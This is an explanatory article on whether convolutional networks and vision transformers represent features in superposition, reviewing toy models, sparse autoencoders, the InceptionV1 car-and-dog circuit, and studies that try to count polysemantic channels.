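# Evidence of superposition in convolutional and vision transformer models

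## What superposition would mean in a vision model

Each layer of a neural network describes its input with a fixed number of values, called its dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more properties of the input than it has dimensions, by assigning them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form. They produced the effect in tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

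The question concerns two families of image models. Convolutional networks, such as InceptionV1 and ResNet, slide small learned filters across a picture, usually to sort photographs into categories. Vision transformers cut the picture into squares and exchange information between them. Well-known examples are CLIP's image encoder, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled images.

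Whether a vision model uses superposition matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's output from its internal workings. If each property had its own value, they could list what each value stands for and then trace the computation. Under superposition no such list exists, so they first have to find the directions that represent properties.

### Activation vectors in the two architectures

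A convolutional network runs the same filters at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the result as a cube of numbers, in which two axes give the position and the third gives the channel, the output of one filter. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 196 activation vectors, one per position, and each of the 512 values in a vector shows how strongly one filter responded there.

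A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and uses a learned linear map to turn each square into a vector called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, gives 196 patch tokens. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. Each block of the transformer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them, so each token is a running sum that passes through the whole network. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation vector.

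Some models have extra learnable tokens called registers, which they can use as scratch space and discard at the output. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed them as a remedy after reporting that a few patch tokens grow unusually large, and that a classifier given one of these tokens recognised the image much better than one given an ordinary patch token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large tokens to a small set of channels and showed that registers can be added to a trained model without retraining it. The large tokens tend to sit on plain background. In a model without registers, the token for a patch of blank sky may therefore carry information about the whole scene, and a researcher who looks only at that patch could mistake that information for unrelated content.

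### Whether a single channel means anything

Rotating the coordinate system used to describe activation vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a single channel is worth studying only if something distinguishes its axis from the other possible axes. In most convolutional networks, the ReLU function does this. It sets negative values to zero in each channel separately, so rotating the vector beforehand would change the result. A coordinate system that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. ResNet adds each block's output to a running sum, much as a transformer does, but it applies a ReLU to the sum every time, so its channels still form a privileged basis.

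*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the activation function causes activation vectors to align with the channels. In a small 24-channel network for handwritten digits, the experiment applied a nonlinear function along 48 chosen directions instead of the usual axes. After training, the activation vectors clustered around those directions and showed no such preference for the channels.

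More ordinary image classifiers provide similar but less clear evidence. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across networks that differed in architecture and training objective. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small convolutional classifiers, rewarding some for matching a reference network and others for departing from it. The matching networks classified better at every layer tested. But the measure of matching covered the whole representation as well as single channels, so rewarding departure may have damaged more than the axes.

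No activation function acts on the residual stream of a transformer. Blocks read from it and write to it through full matrices, and one could rotate the stream, undo the rotation in every matrix and obtain the same network with different coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves this for an idealised class of residual networks. (Inside the blocks there are hidden layers that do apply a nonlinear function to each channel, and those have a privileged basis like that of a convolutional layer.)

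Training can still make the axes of the residual stream differ from other directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters. If no axis were special, the values inside an activation vector should follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random. They ruled out the normalisation steps and rounding error as causes. They suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately, but did not claim to have proved it was the cause.

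The evidence for vision transformers is thinner. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain responses to photographs from the layer outputs of several vision models, then tested how well a few channels could predict them alone. In some transformers, a small subset of channels did as well as the leading principal components, while randomly rotated axes did not. With the architecture held fixed, this specialisation was stronger after CLIP's training or self-supervised training than after supervised training on labelled photographs, so the architecture cannot be the only cause. Language models show a reliable but small preference for their native axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched the axes of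 one model to those of another and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. There is therefore some reason to expect a single channel in a residual stream to be meaningful, but less than for a channel that follows a ReLU.

### The two conditions

Suppose that a layer has $m$ channels and that the network represents $d$ features, properties of the input such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. In the additive model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use in their survey of the field, the activation vector is a weighted sum:

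$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the given input and $w_i$ is its feature direction. The features are in superposition if they outnumber the dimensions, $d > m$, and a single decoder can recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. A decoder is a function that takes $h$ and returns an estimate of every $f_i$. Shi and colleagues score each feature by $R^2$, the share of its variance that the decoder recovers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Their formal definition requires overlapping directions instead of $d > m$, so it also covers a small group of overlapping features in a layer with dimensions to spare. They measure the number of readable features per dimension separately.

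The condition about the decoder keeps the claim from being empty. Anyone can draw a thousand arrows in a plane and name a feature after each, but the values would be beyond recovery. The obstacle is interference. Projecting $h$ onto the direction $w_i$, with all directions of length 1, gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

and every term in the sum is a false signal from another active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$.

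An example with three features in two channels shows how a network can tolerate interference between features. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. The decoder projects the activation onto each direction and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Channel values | Reading along the three directions | After ReLU |
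|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading to half strength. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

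How much information this scheme garbles depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. If each of the three features is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, then about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one. If each is active on 30 per cent of inputs, that share rises to about a third, and the scheme garbles a large part of what it stores.

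Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap. A version without the ReLU did not do this at any sparsity. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could check the learned directions against them. Nobody can do this for InceptionV1 or DINOv2, because their true features aren't known in advance.

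How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one channel, and one raises its value while the other lowers it. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, a ReLU decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers half, however sparse the features are. Researchers often test whether a layer represents a concept by fitting a linear probe, which is a linear decoder for that one concept. A poor probe score therefore does not necessarily mean that the feature is absent.

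Features in superposition can overlap less in a wider layer. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest absolute overlap between any two is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. For three features in two channels, this bound is 0.5, the value in the table. For 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, a common width for a vision transformer, it is about 0.034, although training may not find an arrangement this even.

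### Polysemantic channels without superposition

A channel is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, as one channel of InceptionV1 does to cats and cars, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A polysemantic channel does not by itself show that the model uses superposition.

If two features each start on their own channel and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Feature 1 now raises both channels, while feature 2 lowers the first and raises the second. Both channels are polysemantic, but the directions are still at right angles, so projecting onto them recovers both values exactly, even when both features are active. The rotation produces a distributed representation, in which the network writes a feature on many channels, whether or not features outnumber dimensions. This example isn't superposition,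 because there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and distributed representation. Superposition implies polysemantic channels, because there are more features than channels, but channels can be polysemantic without superposition. Superposition does not strictly require distributed representations either, since several features could share one channel and appear nowhere else. A layer whose channels were all monosemantic would therefore be evidence against superposition, so studying single channels has some use even where it cannot settle whether superposition is present.

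The rotated case suits a residual stream better than a convolutional layer. After a ReLU, no channel is negative, and two directions without negative entries are orthogonal only if they share no channels. So if each feature produces only its own direction when active alone, two features that share a channel after a ReLU must overlap. But overlap between two features does not show that there are more features than channels.

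Training can also put two features on one channel by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed this with theory and small experiments. Random starting weights may tie two features to the same channel, and training then strengthens the tie, even where there are enough channels for each feature to have its own. With $m$ channels, a given pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same one. In a layer with 256 features and 4,096 channels, sixteen times as many as it needs, about eight pairs would start on the same channel.

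Noise is another cause of polysemanticity. Dropout, a common training technique, erases a random fraction of the channels at each step, so a feature stored on a single channel is lost whenever that channel is erased. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculated that if dropout erases a fifth of the channels at each of five layers, a code without redundancy keeps about a third of its original capacity, while an error-correcting code that spreads each item over several channels can keep 80 per cent. Such a code makes channels polysemantic, but unlike superposition, it uses more dimensions per feature than storage alone requires. In an image autoencoder built on ResNet, Marshall and Kirchner found signs of some redundancy in the early and late layers and less in between, so the relative importance of the causes may well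 differ from layer to layer.

There is also a duller possibility. The channel may track one property that the researcher does not recognise as one.

### What a sparse autoencoder estimates

Since the feature directions of a trained network are unknown, researchers have to estimate them from activation vectors. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with one hidden layer. From an activation vector $h$ with $m$ values, its encoder computes the activations $z$ of $n$ latents, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

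$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the dictionary direction of one latent, and each latent is a candidate for a feature. In the classic version, fitting minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

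A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns. The penalty also shrinks the activations that should remain. The TopK version avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest latent activations for each vector, setting the others to zero and minimising the reconstruction error alone.

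The L0 of a fitted dictionary is the average number of latents active on one activation vector, and its expansion factor is $n/m$. An SAE with 6,144 latents on tokens of 768 dimensions has an expansion factor of 8, and an L0 of 32 would mean that it reconstructs each token from an average of 32 of those 6,144 directions. The researcher chooses the expansion factor before fitting, so a factor of 8 is not evidence that the layer holds eight times as many features as dimensions. The number of features the layer effectively holds has to be estimated separately.

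The fit estimates a set of directions that can rebuild the activation vectors of a particular collection of images, using only a few directions for each vector. These match the feature directions if features add up linearly, if they are sparse, and if no other dictionary rebuilds the vectors equally well. The last condition may not hold. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows, under toy-model assumptions, that latents become polysemantic when concepts occur together in the data, because merging them lowers the reconstruction error achievable at a given sparsity. Concepts often occur together in photographs, such as boats with water and saddles with horses. The encoder can also misestimate features when overlapping ones are active at once, because it is a linear map followed by a ReLU, like the reader in the three-feature example.

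### From weak evidence to strong

Polysemantic channels fit the theory of superposition but are the weakest evidence for it, because rotation, accidental sharing and redundancy would also produce them. In its discussion, *Toy Models of Superposition* nevertheless treats them as the best available check on the theory.

Finding a concept spread over many channels is slightly more informative. If a combination of many channels tracks a concept clearly better than the best single channel does, accidental sharing of single channels cannot be the explanation, because each feature would still sit on one channel. Rotation and redundancy could still explain the result, and rotation is expected by default in a residual stream, which only weakly favors any axis.

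An overcomplete set of interpretable directions is the first of these observations to bear on how many features the layer represents. Such a set has more directions than the layer has dimensions, and each direction is active on images that share a recognisable property. The strength of this evidence depends on how distinct the directions are. Near-duplicates count as one feature, as do ten latents that split a single feature between them. The directions might also describe regularities in the photographs that later layers ignore. Shi and colleagues make the general point that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well in words.

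Experimenters can address that gap with interventions, in which they remove or add the activation along one direction and check whether the output changes as the direction's label predicts. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the mere presence of information in a layer up to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to, and they place causal tests near the top. A successful intervention on one direction doesn't show how many others there are, and it may work even along a direction that natural images hardly ever activate. The strongest evidence for superposition would combine a check for interference with causal tests on more directions than the layer has dimensions. In the three-feature example, adding feature 2 to an input that contains feature 1 halves the reading of feature 1. If later layers of a vision model responded to such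 additions with errors of the predicted size, rotation could not explain the errors, because adding activation along one direction doesn't change the reading along another at right angles to it.

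## Channels that respond to unrelated things

Some channels of image classifiers are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Superposition would explain why, and much of the interest in superposition came from these channels, but they are weak evidence for it. Photographs and generated images can show that a channel responds to both cats and cars, but one has to look at the network's weights to learn how the response to cars arises.

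### Two ways of reading a channel

Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by running a large collection of photographs through the network and looking at the ones that give the channel its highest values. Most of the work described here uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers typically inspect between nine and a hundred photographs per channel. In a convolutional network, the channel has a value at every position, so they must also choose how to rank the photographs. Ranking by the single highest value favours small details, while using the average over all positions favours things that fill the frame.

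Feature visualisation builds an image from random noise instead of using photographs. It computes how a small change to each pixel would change the channel's value, adjusts the pixels to raise that value, and repeats the process many times. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on the inner workings of InceptionV1, that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the channel's value. Photographs alone cannot establish this causal link, because a channel that responds to grass will also pick out photographs of cows standing in it.

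Both methods can mislead. The hundred photographs that activate a channel most strongly are a tiny sample of 1.3 million. The channel may reach half its maximum on thousands of others for a different reason, and the sample would include none of them, although later layers still receive those weaker activations. A single run of feature visualisation may show only one of the channel's properties, or blend several into an unreadable image. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) found such a blend in an InceptionV3 channel that responds to apples and to sports fields. Its visualisation was unrecognisable until they separated the two.

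A coherent set of images is also weak evidence that a channel has a special meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, ranked images along random directions in activation space and found the top ones as coherent as those for single channels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than channels did. One likely reason random directions look coherent is that photographs of the same category lie close together in the later layers, so the top images along almost any direction will include several of the same kind. Any count of polysemantic channels therefore needs a comparison with random directions or another baseline with no special meaning.

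### Cat faces and car fronts

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sorted the images that activate a unit into groups and generated a separate visualisation for each group. In their best-known example, the output unit for "grocery store" responds to both storefronts and rows of produce. These look nothing alike, but both show grocery stores, so a classifier that ignored either would be less accurate.

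A year later, *Feature Visualization* described a harder case, which Olah and colleagues made famous in *Zoom In*. Channel 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, three things that no single ImageNet category covers.

Olah and colleagues use the visualisation to argue that the channel does not simply track one property that cats and cars share. The image contains the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The front of a car does resemble a face, because it is symmetrical and has two bright round lights. But if the channel responded only to paired bright circles, adding legs or whiskers, which cars lack, would not have increased its activation during optimisation.

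This argument is good but not conclusive, because people are not reliable judges of what things have in common. The same essay describes some early channels of InceptionV1 that seemed puzzling at first but turned out to have a simple explanation. They respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Other channels that seem to mix unrelated things may sometimes have a similar explanation that no one has found yet.

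Showing that a channel responds to only one thing is harder still. Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence for a family of curve-detecting channels. They used visualisations, photographs, synthetic curves at many angles, and photographs rotated step by step until one channel stopped responding and the next started. They also read the curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, checked that later channels use the output to build circles and spirals, and hand-wrote replacement weights that behaved much like the originals. They still acknowledged that they might have missed things that are rare or activate the channels only weakly. Most studies that call a channel monosemantic rely on one or two of these tests.

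Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found channels in the ResNet image encoder of a CLIP model that respond to photographs of a famous person, drawings of that person and images of the person's written name. A face and a written name look almost nothing alike, but CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which rewards treating them as the same when they refer to the same person. Such a channel is polysemantic if judged by the appearance of the images it responds to, but among the more monosemantic channels found if judged by their meaning.

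### A car detector spread over dog channels

The strongest case in *Zoom In* comes from the weights between mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, and the next layer.

One channel in the mixed4c layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights make it activate when earlier channels detect windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. It appears to respond to nothing else. The weights leading out of this channel spread its signal across several channels in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, so some of those channels also respond to cars. ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many channels to tell them apart.

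Top-activating images could have shown that those channels respond to both dogs and cars, but they could not have ruled out a shared property that causes both responses. The weights come close to ruling this out. If a shared property were responsible, the dog and car signals should arrive through the same inputs, but the car signal arrives through a separate input, from a channel that had already distinguished cars from everything else. The weights also apply to every image, not only the hundred that activate the channel most strongly, and they can be used to make predictions. For example, setting the connection from the car channel to zero should weaken the response to cars but preserve the response to dogs.

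Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic channels are "in some sense, deliberate". The network could tell cars from dogs and training mixed them afterwards, so the mixed channels did not result from an inability to separate the two. They explain the mixing as a way to save channels. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can recover each, and the network does not have to reserve a channel for cars.

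An invented example shows why it helps to spread the car signal thinly. Suppose sixteen channels each detect a different dog property, and a car raises all sixteen by 0.25. Seventeen features then share sixteen channels, and the car direction has length 1, since $16 \times 0.25^2 = 1$. The reading along the car direction is 1 when a car is present and 0.25 when a single dog property is fully active. Each dog channel also reads 0.25 when only a car is present. A threshold at 0.25 removes both false signals. The arrangement fails when a dog shows four of the sixteen properties at once, because the reading along the car direction is then $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, the same as for a car.

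The InceptionV1 circuit shows that cars and dogs share channels after a ReLU. If each feature produces only its own direction when it is active alone, the argument in the previous section implies that their directions overlap. Accidental sharing of the kind Lecomte and colleagues described seems a less natural explanation for a signal that goes to several dog channels at once, though random starting weights could in principle have favoured all of them. The circuit does not show that the layer represents more features than it has channels. The claim that later layers can recover the two signals rests on a geometric argument, and the essay reports no measurement of what happens when a dog is in front of a car.

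Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate layer that reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights on either side of this layer into a single set, which leaves out the ReLU in between. The combined weights therefore only approximate the computation, though they are a fair guide to which channels excite which others.

Polysemantic channels also make this kind of analysis much harder. If a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The car circuit is easy to understand largely because it starts with a channel that has only one meaning.

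### Attempts to count

A single circuit cannot show how common such channels are. Several research teams have since tried to survey whole layers. Nearly all of them begin by collecting the images that activate a channel most and checking whether those images fall into separate clusters. They differ in what they compare to form the clusters.

O'Mahony and colleagues compared activation vectors in Mixed_7b, a layer with 2,048 channels near the end of InceptionV3, using 130 photographs from each ImageNet category. For each channel, they took the 100 photographs with the highest average activation and measured the distances between their complete activation vectors, averaged over positions. They then merged neighbouring photographs into clusters until the distances exceeded a chosen threshold, and discarded clusters with fewer than five members.

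Channel 35's photographs formed one cluster of apples and one of sports scenes. A third cluster, of three photographs of net-like patterns, fell below the minimum size. Channel 16's photographs came from many categories but formed a single cluster because they all showed elliptical shapes. The paper reports that most of the channels analysed showed some polysemanticity, but its main text gives no percentage. In a small test with four questions, all eight participants could pick out an image that belonged to a different cluster, so people could tell at least the tested clusters apart.

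The weakness of this approach is that an activation vector describes everything in the photograph, including things that don't affect the channel. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its photographs may also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make the activation vectors less similar even though the channel doesn't respond to them.

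Their remedy is to group images by what drives the channel. For a channel $k$ and each of its 100 top images, they compute how much every channel $i$ of the layer below contributed to its activation $A_k$:

$$R_i = A_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

The first factor is the activation of the lower channel, and the second is how strongly channel $k$ depends on it. If dogs and mazes activate the same channel through different lower channels, the lists of contributions should fall into two clusters. Dreyer and colleagues treat each cluster as a "virtual" channel. This in effect applies the reasoning of the car circuit to a whole layer, without anyone tracing the connections by hand.

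Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the penultimate layer of three ResNets. It separated unrelated things that activated the same channel, such as lipstick and wild boar, printed letters and orcas, and badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. To judge how many channels were polysemantic, they cropped each channel's top images to the part that mattered and passed the crops through CLIP. They then sorted the crops into two clusters by their CLIP vectors, rather than their contributions, and measured how much closer the crops were within clusters than across them. The difference was modest for most of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and large for a few hundred.

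*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also groups activations by what drives the channel, but then replaces the channel with several subunits. Its main experiments use the last linear map in the final block of DINOv2, which computes 768 channels from 3,072 hidden channels. Because the map is linear, each hidden channel's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. DUNE clusters these contributions and matches each cluster to a subunit. If a hidden channel contributes mainly to one cluster, the matching subunit receives that channel's weight. The subunits share the remaining weights equally. They always add up to the original channel, so the network's output does not change.

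DUNE also includes much weaker activations than the earlier methods. It samples two tokens from each ImageNet training photograph, about 2.6 million in all, and for each channel clusters the 60,000 to 400,000 tokens that activate it most. In one configuration, which used 60,000 tokens per channel, it split 673 of the 768 channels, or 88 per cent.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, instead give each channel a score. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, known as layer3 and layer4, and represented each patch by its CLIP vector. They then sorted the vectors into between two and five clusters. The index multiplies three quantities:

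$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

$\hat S$ measures how well separated the clusters are, $\hat Q$ how closely they follow the category labels of the photographs, and $\hat D$ how much better the best match from a list of 1,602 text prompts fits each cluster than the runner-up does. Gupta and Kumar compare each quantity with its values under some form of randomisation and rescale it so that chance gives 0.5. A channel with no structure should therefore score about $0.5^3 = 0.125$. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores separated real channels from the randomised baseline at 0.987 for layer4 and 0.940 for layer3.

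| Study | Network and layer | What decides the grouping | Examples per channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues | InceptionV3, Mixed_7b | The layer's own activation vectors | 100 photographs | A majority of the channels analysed are polysemantic |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-50, penultimate layer | CLIP vectors of cropped images | 100 photographs | A few hundred of 2,048 channels split clearly |
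| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4 | CLIP vectors of patches | 50 patches | Higher scores in layer4 than in layer3 |
| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2, final block | Contributions from the hidden layer | 60,000 tokens | 673 of 768 channels split |

### How much the counts depend on the method

The reported share of a layer's channels that respond to unrelated things ranges from perhaps a sixth to nearly nine tenths in these results. The networks differ, but most of the spread probably comes from differences in how the studies define such channels.

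Channel 1 in the InceptionV3 study responds to underwater scenes. At one threshold, the clustering separates scuba divers from coral and other scenery, giving two concepts, but at a higher threshold the clusters merge into one. O'Mahony and colleagues reasonably conclude that concepts may vary continuously. The share of channels counted as polysemantic therefore depends partly on the threshold, and there is no natural value for it.

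The ResNet-50 results contain a similar discrepancy. Dreyer and colleagues also show five randomly chosen channels and describe three as polysemantic. If "a few hundred" means about a fifth of the layer, a random five would include three or more polysemantic channels only about 6 per cent of the time. This could be chance, or more channels may count as polysemantic when people judge the images than when the CLIP measure is used.

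Using CLIP creates another problem, because it groups images by what they depict. One ResNet-50 channel appears to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills in one cluster and the dogs in another, so the channel looks polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues report this as a limitation of their own measure and ask whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to people or things that the network treats differently. Evidence about superposition requires the latter, because a channel that detects triangles carries one feature regardless of which objects contain them.

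Grouping by contributions avoids that error but can introduce another. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in channels that respond to either pose. The inputs to such a channel fall into two clean clusters. PURE and DUNE both treat different inputs as different concepts, which implies that the channel should be split in two, although most people would say it detects one thing. Olah and colleagues call these channels multifaceted and reserve "polysemantic" for channels that respond to unrelated things. No automatic method described here can reliably distinguish the two kinds.

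An experiment by Bağcı and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They split the same DINOv2 channels in five ways, each time into about eight times as many units, and scored the results by three standards. The coherence score is the average similarity of a unit's 100 top images, measured with DINOv2's own activation vectors. For the prediction score, they chose the one concept that best describes a unit and calculated how well its presence predicts the unit's activation on new images, as a correlation multiplied by 100. For the third standard, three vision-language models judged which grids of top images looked more coherent, and these judgments gave a ranking of the five methods.

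| How the channels were split | Coherence | Prediction | Rank with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 36.2 | 10.5 | – |
| Into random groups of weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| By activation vectors, density-based clustering | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| By activation vectors, k-means clustering | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| By contributions, k-means clustering | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| By contributions, density-based clustering (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

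Clustering the activation vectors scores highest on coherence by a wide margin, but only because coherence is computed from the same vectors. The judges ranked one of the clustering versions last, below even the random split. Any study that forms and evaluates its groups in the same space can inflate its scores in this way.

The random split is the most useful row in the table because it produces as many units as DUNE but leaves coherence unchanged and barely improves prediction. The inputs to DINOv2's channels therefore have a grouped structure, and DUNE's improvement doesn't come merely from having more units to choose from. The prediction score covers the whole range of activations, and the best single concept for an unsplit channel predicts its activation with an average correlation of only about 0.1. This could be partly because the available concepts don't always include the right one.

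An intervention supports the same reading. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, and tried to remove one object from its description by suppressing the subunits that most favoured that object. At a setting that removed the object from 54 per cent of the captions, 67 per cent of the other objects in the original captions remained. When they suppressed whole channels instead, the best result at a similar removal rate (55 per cent) kept only 41 per cent of the other objects. Suppressing a whole channel therefore removes more unrelated content than suppressing only the relevant part of it.

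The 673 split channels do not give a count of features. The number of tokens and the minimum cluster size were adjusted until the number of subunits matched that of the sparse autoencoders used for comparison, so the experiment does not measure the total. Subunits of different channels may also represent the same concept, which a total would count more than once. The 768 channels also feed the residual stream, where rotation alone would make most of them polysemantic even if DINOv2 had fewer features than dimensions. Rotation is a weaker explanation for polysemantic channels in ResNet-50, because those channels follow a ReLU. The gains in DINOv2 only partly carry over to ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, where DUNE raised the coherence score from 9.9 to 32.7 but left the prediction score almost unchanged, at 18.2 before and 18.5 after.

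The polysemanticity index has more serious problems. Gupta and Kumar estimate what $\hat S$ would be by chance by rotating all the CLIP vectors of a channel's patches together. Rotation leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the clusters and their separation should not change either. This baseline therefore cannot test for clustering, and it is hard to see how $\hat S$ could have perfectly distinguished layer4 channels from it, as the paper reports. The baseline for $\hat Q$, which shuffles the cluster labels, is sound but easy to beat, because CLIP places pictures of the same category close together. Fifty pictures of dogs and windmills would pass the test whether or not they had anything to do with a channel, and so would the triangle detector.

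The rankings are not very stable either. Scores from 40 patches per channel correlate at only about 0.42 with scores from 50. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the text encoder used to compute $\hat D$, the old and new values for 200 channels correlated at about 0.21. Such a score may describe a layer on average, but it is a poor measure of any particular channel.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the image patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation slightly, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as proof that the clusters are real, and it does show that the channel responds differently to them. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the channel responds to both. If columns and foliage each activate a channel strongly, pasting foliage over a column should keep the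 activation high. Perhaps the patch's surroundings matter, or one cluster activates the channel much less than the other.

### Whether later layers are more polysemantic

Several of these studies suggest that polysemantic channels become more common with depth. Gupta and Kumar found that the median channel in layer4 of ResNet-50 scored higher than three quarters of the channels in layer3. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that Mixed_7b has many polysemantic channels because a late layer has to represent a very large number of complex concepts. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah and colleagues sorted most of the channels in that network's first five layers into recognisable families, such as detectors of edges, colour contrasts, curves and textures.

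The theory gives some reason to expect rare features to share channels more often than common ones, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so overlapping edge detectors would interfere with each other constantly. Few photographs contain a badger, and even fewer contain both a badger and a hot dog, so detectors for those two objects would rarely interfere.

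Polysemantic channels are much easier to notice in late layers, where they respond to recognizably different objects, such as cats and cars. Early channels respond to patterns without names, so a channel that responds to two of them may look like a detector for one slightly odd pattern. For instance, InceptionV1 has an early channel that responds to two different curves but looks at a glance like an ordinary curve detector.

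The polysemanticity index could give a layer3 channel a lower score than an equally mixed channel in layer4. Two of the index's three factors are higher when clusters match object categories or short text descriptions. The high-scoring channels in layer3 respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework, which occur across many categories, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The patches from layer4 are also larger, because its channels respond to a wider area of the image, so CLIP has more of each object to recognise.

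Other comparisons are inconclusive. Dreyer and colleagues saw signs of less polysemanticity in ResNet-34 than in the deeper ResNet-101, but ResNet-34's penultimate layer is also narrower (512 channels versus 2,048), and the researchers left the question open. In DINOv2, the coherence score of unsplit channels showed no clear change between layer 10 (37.0) and layer 12 (36.2), but both layers are near the end of the network.

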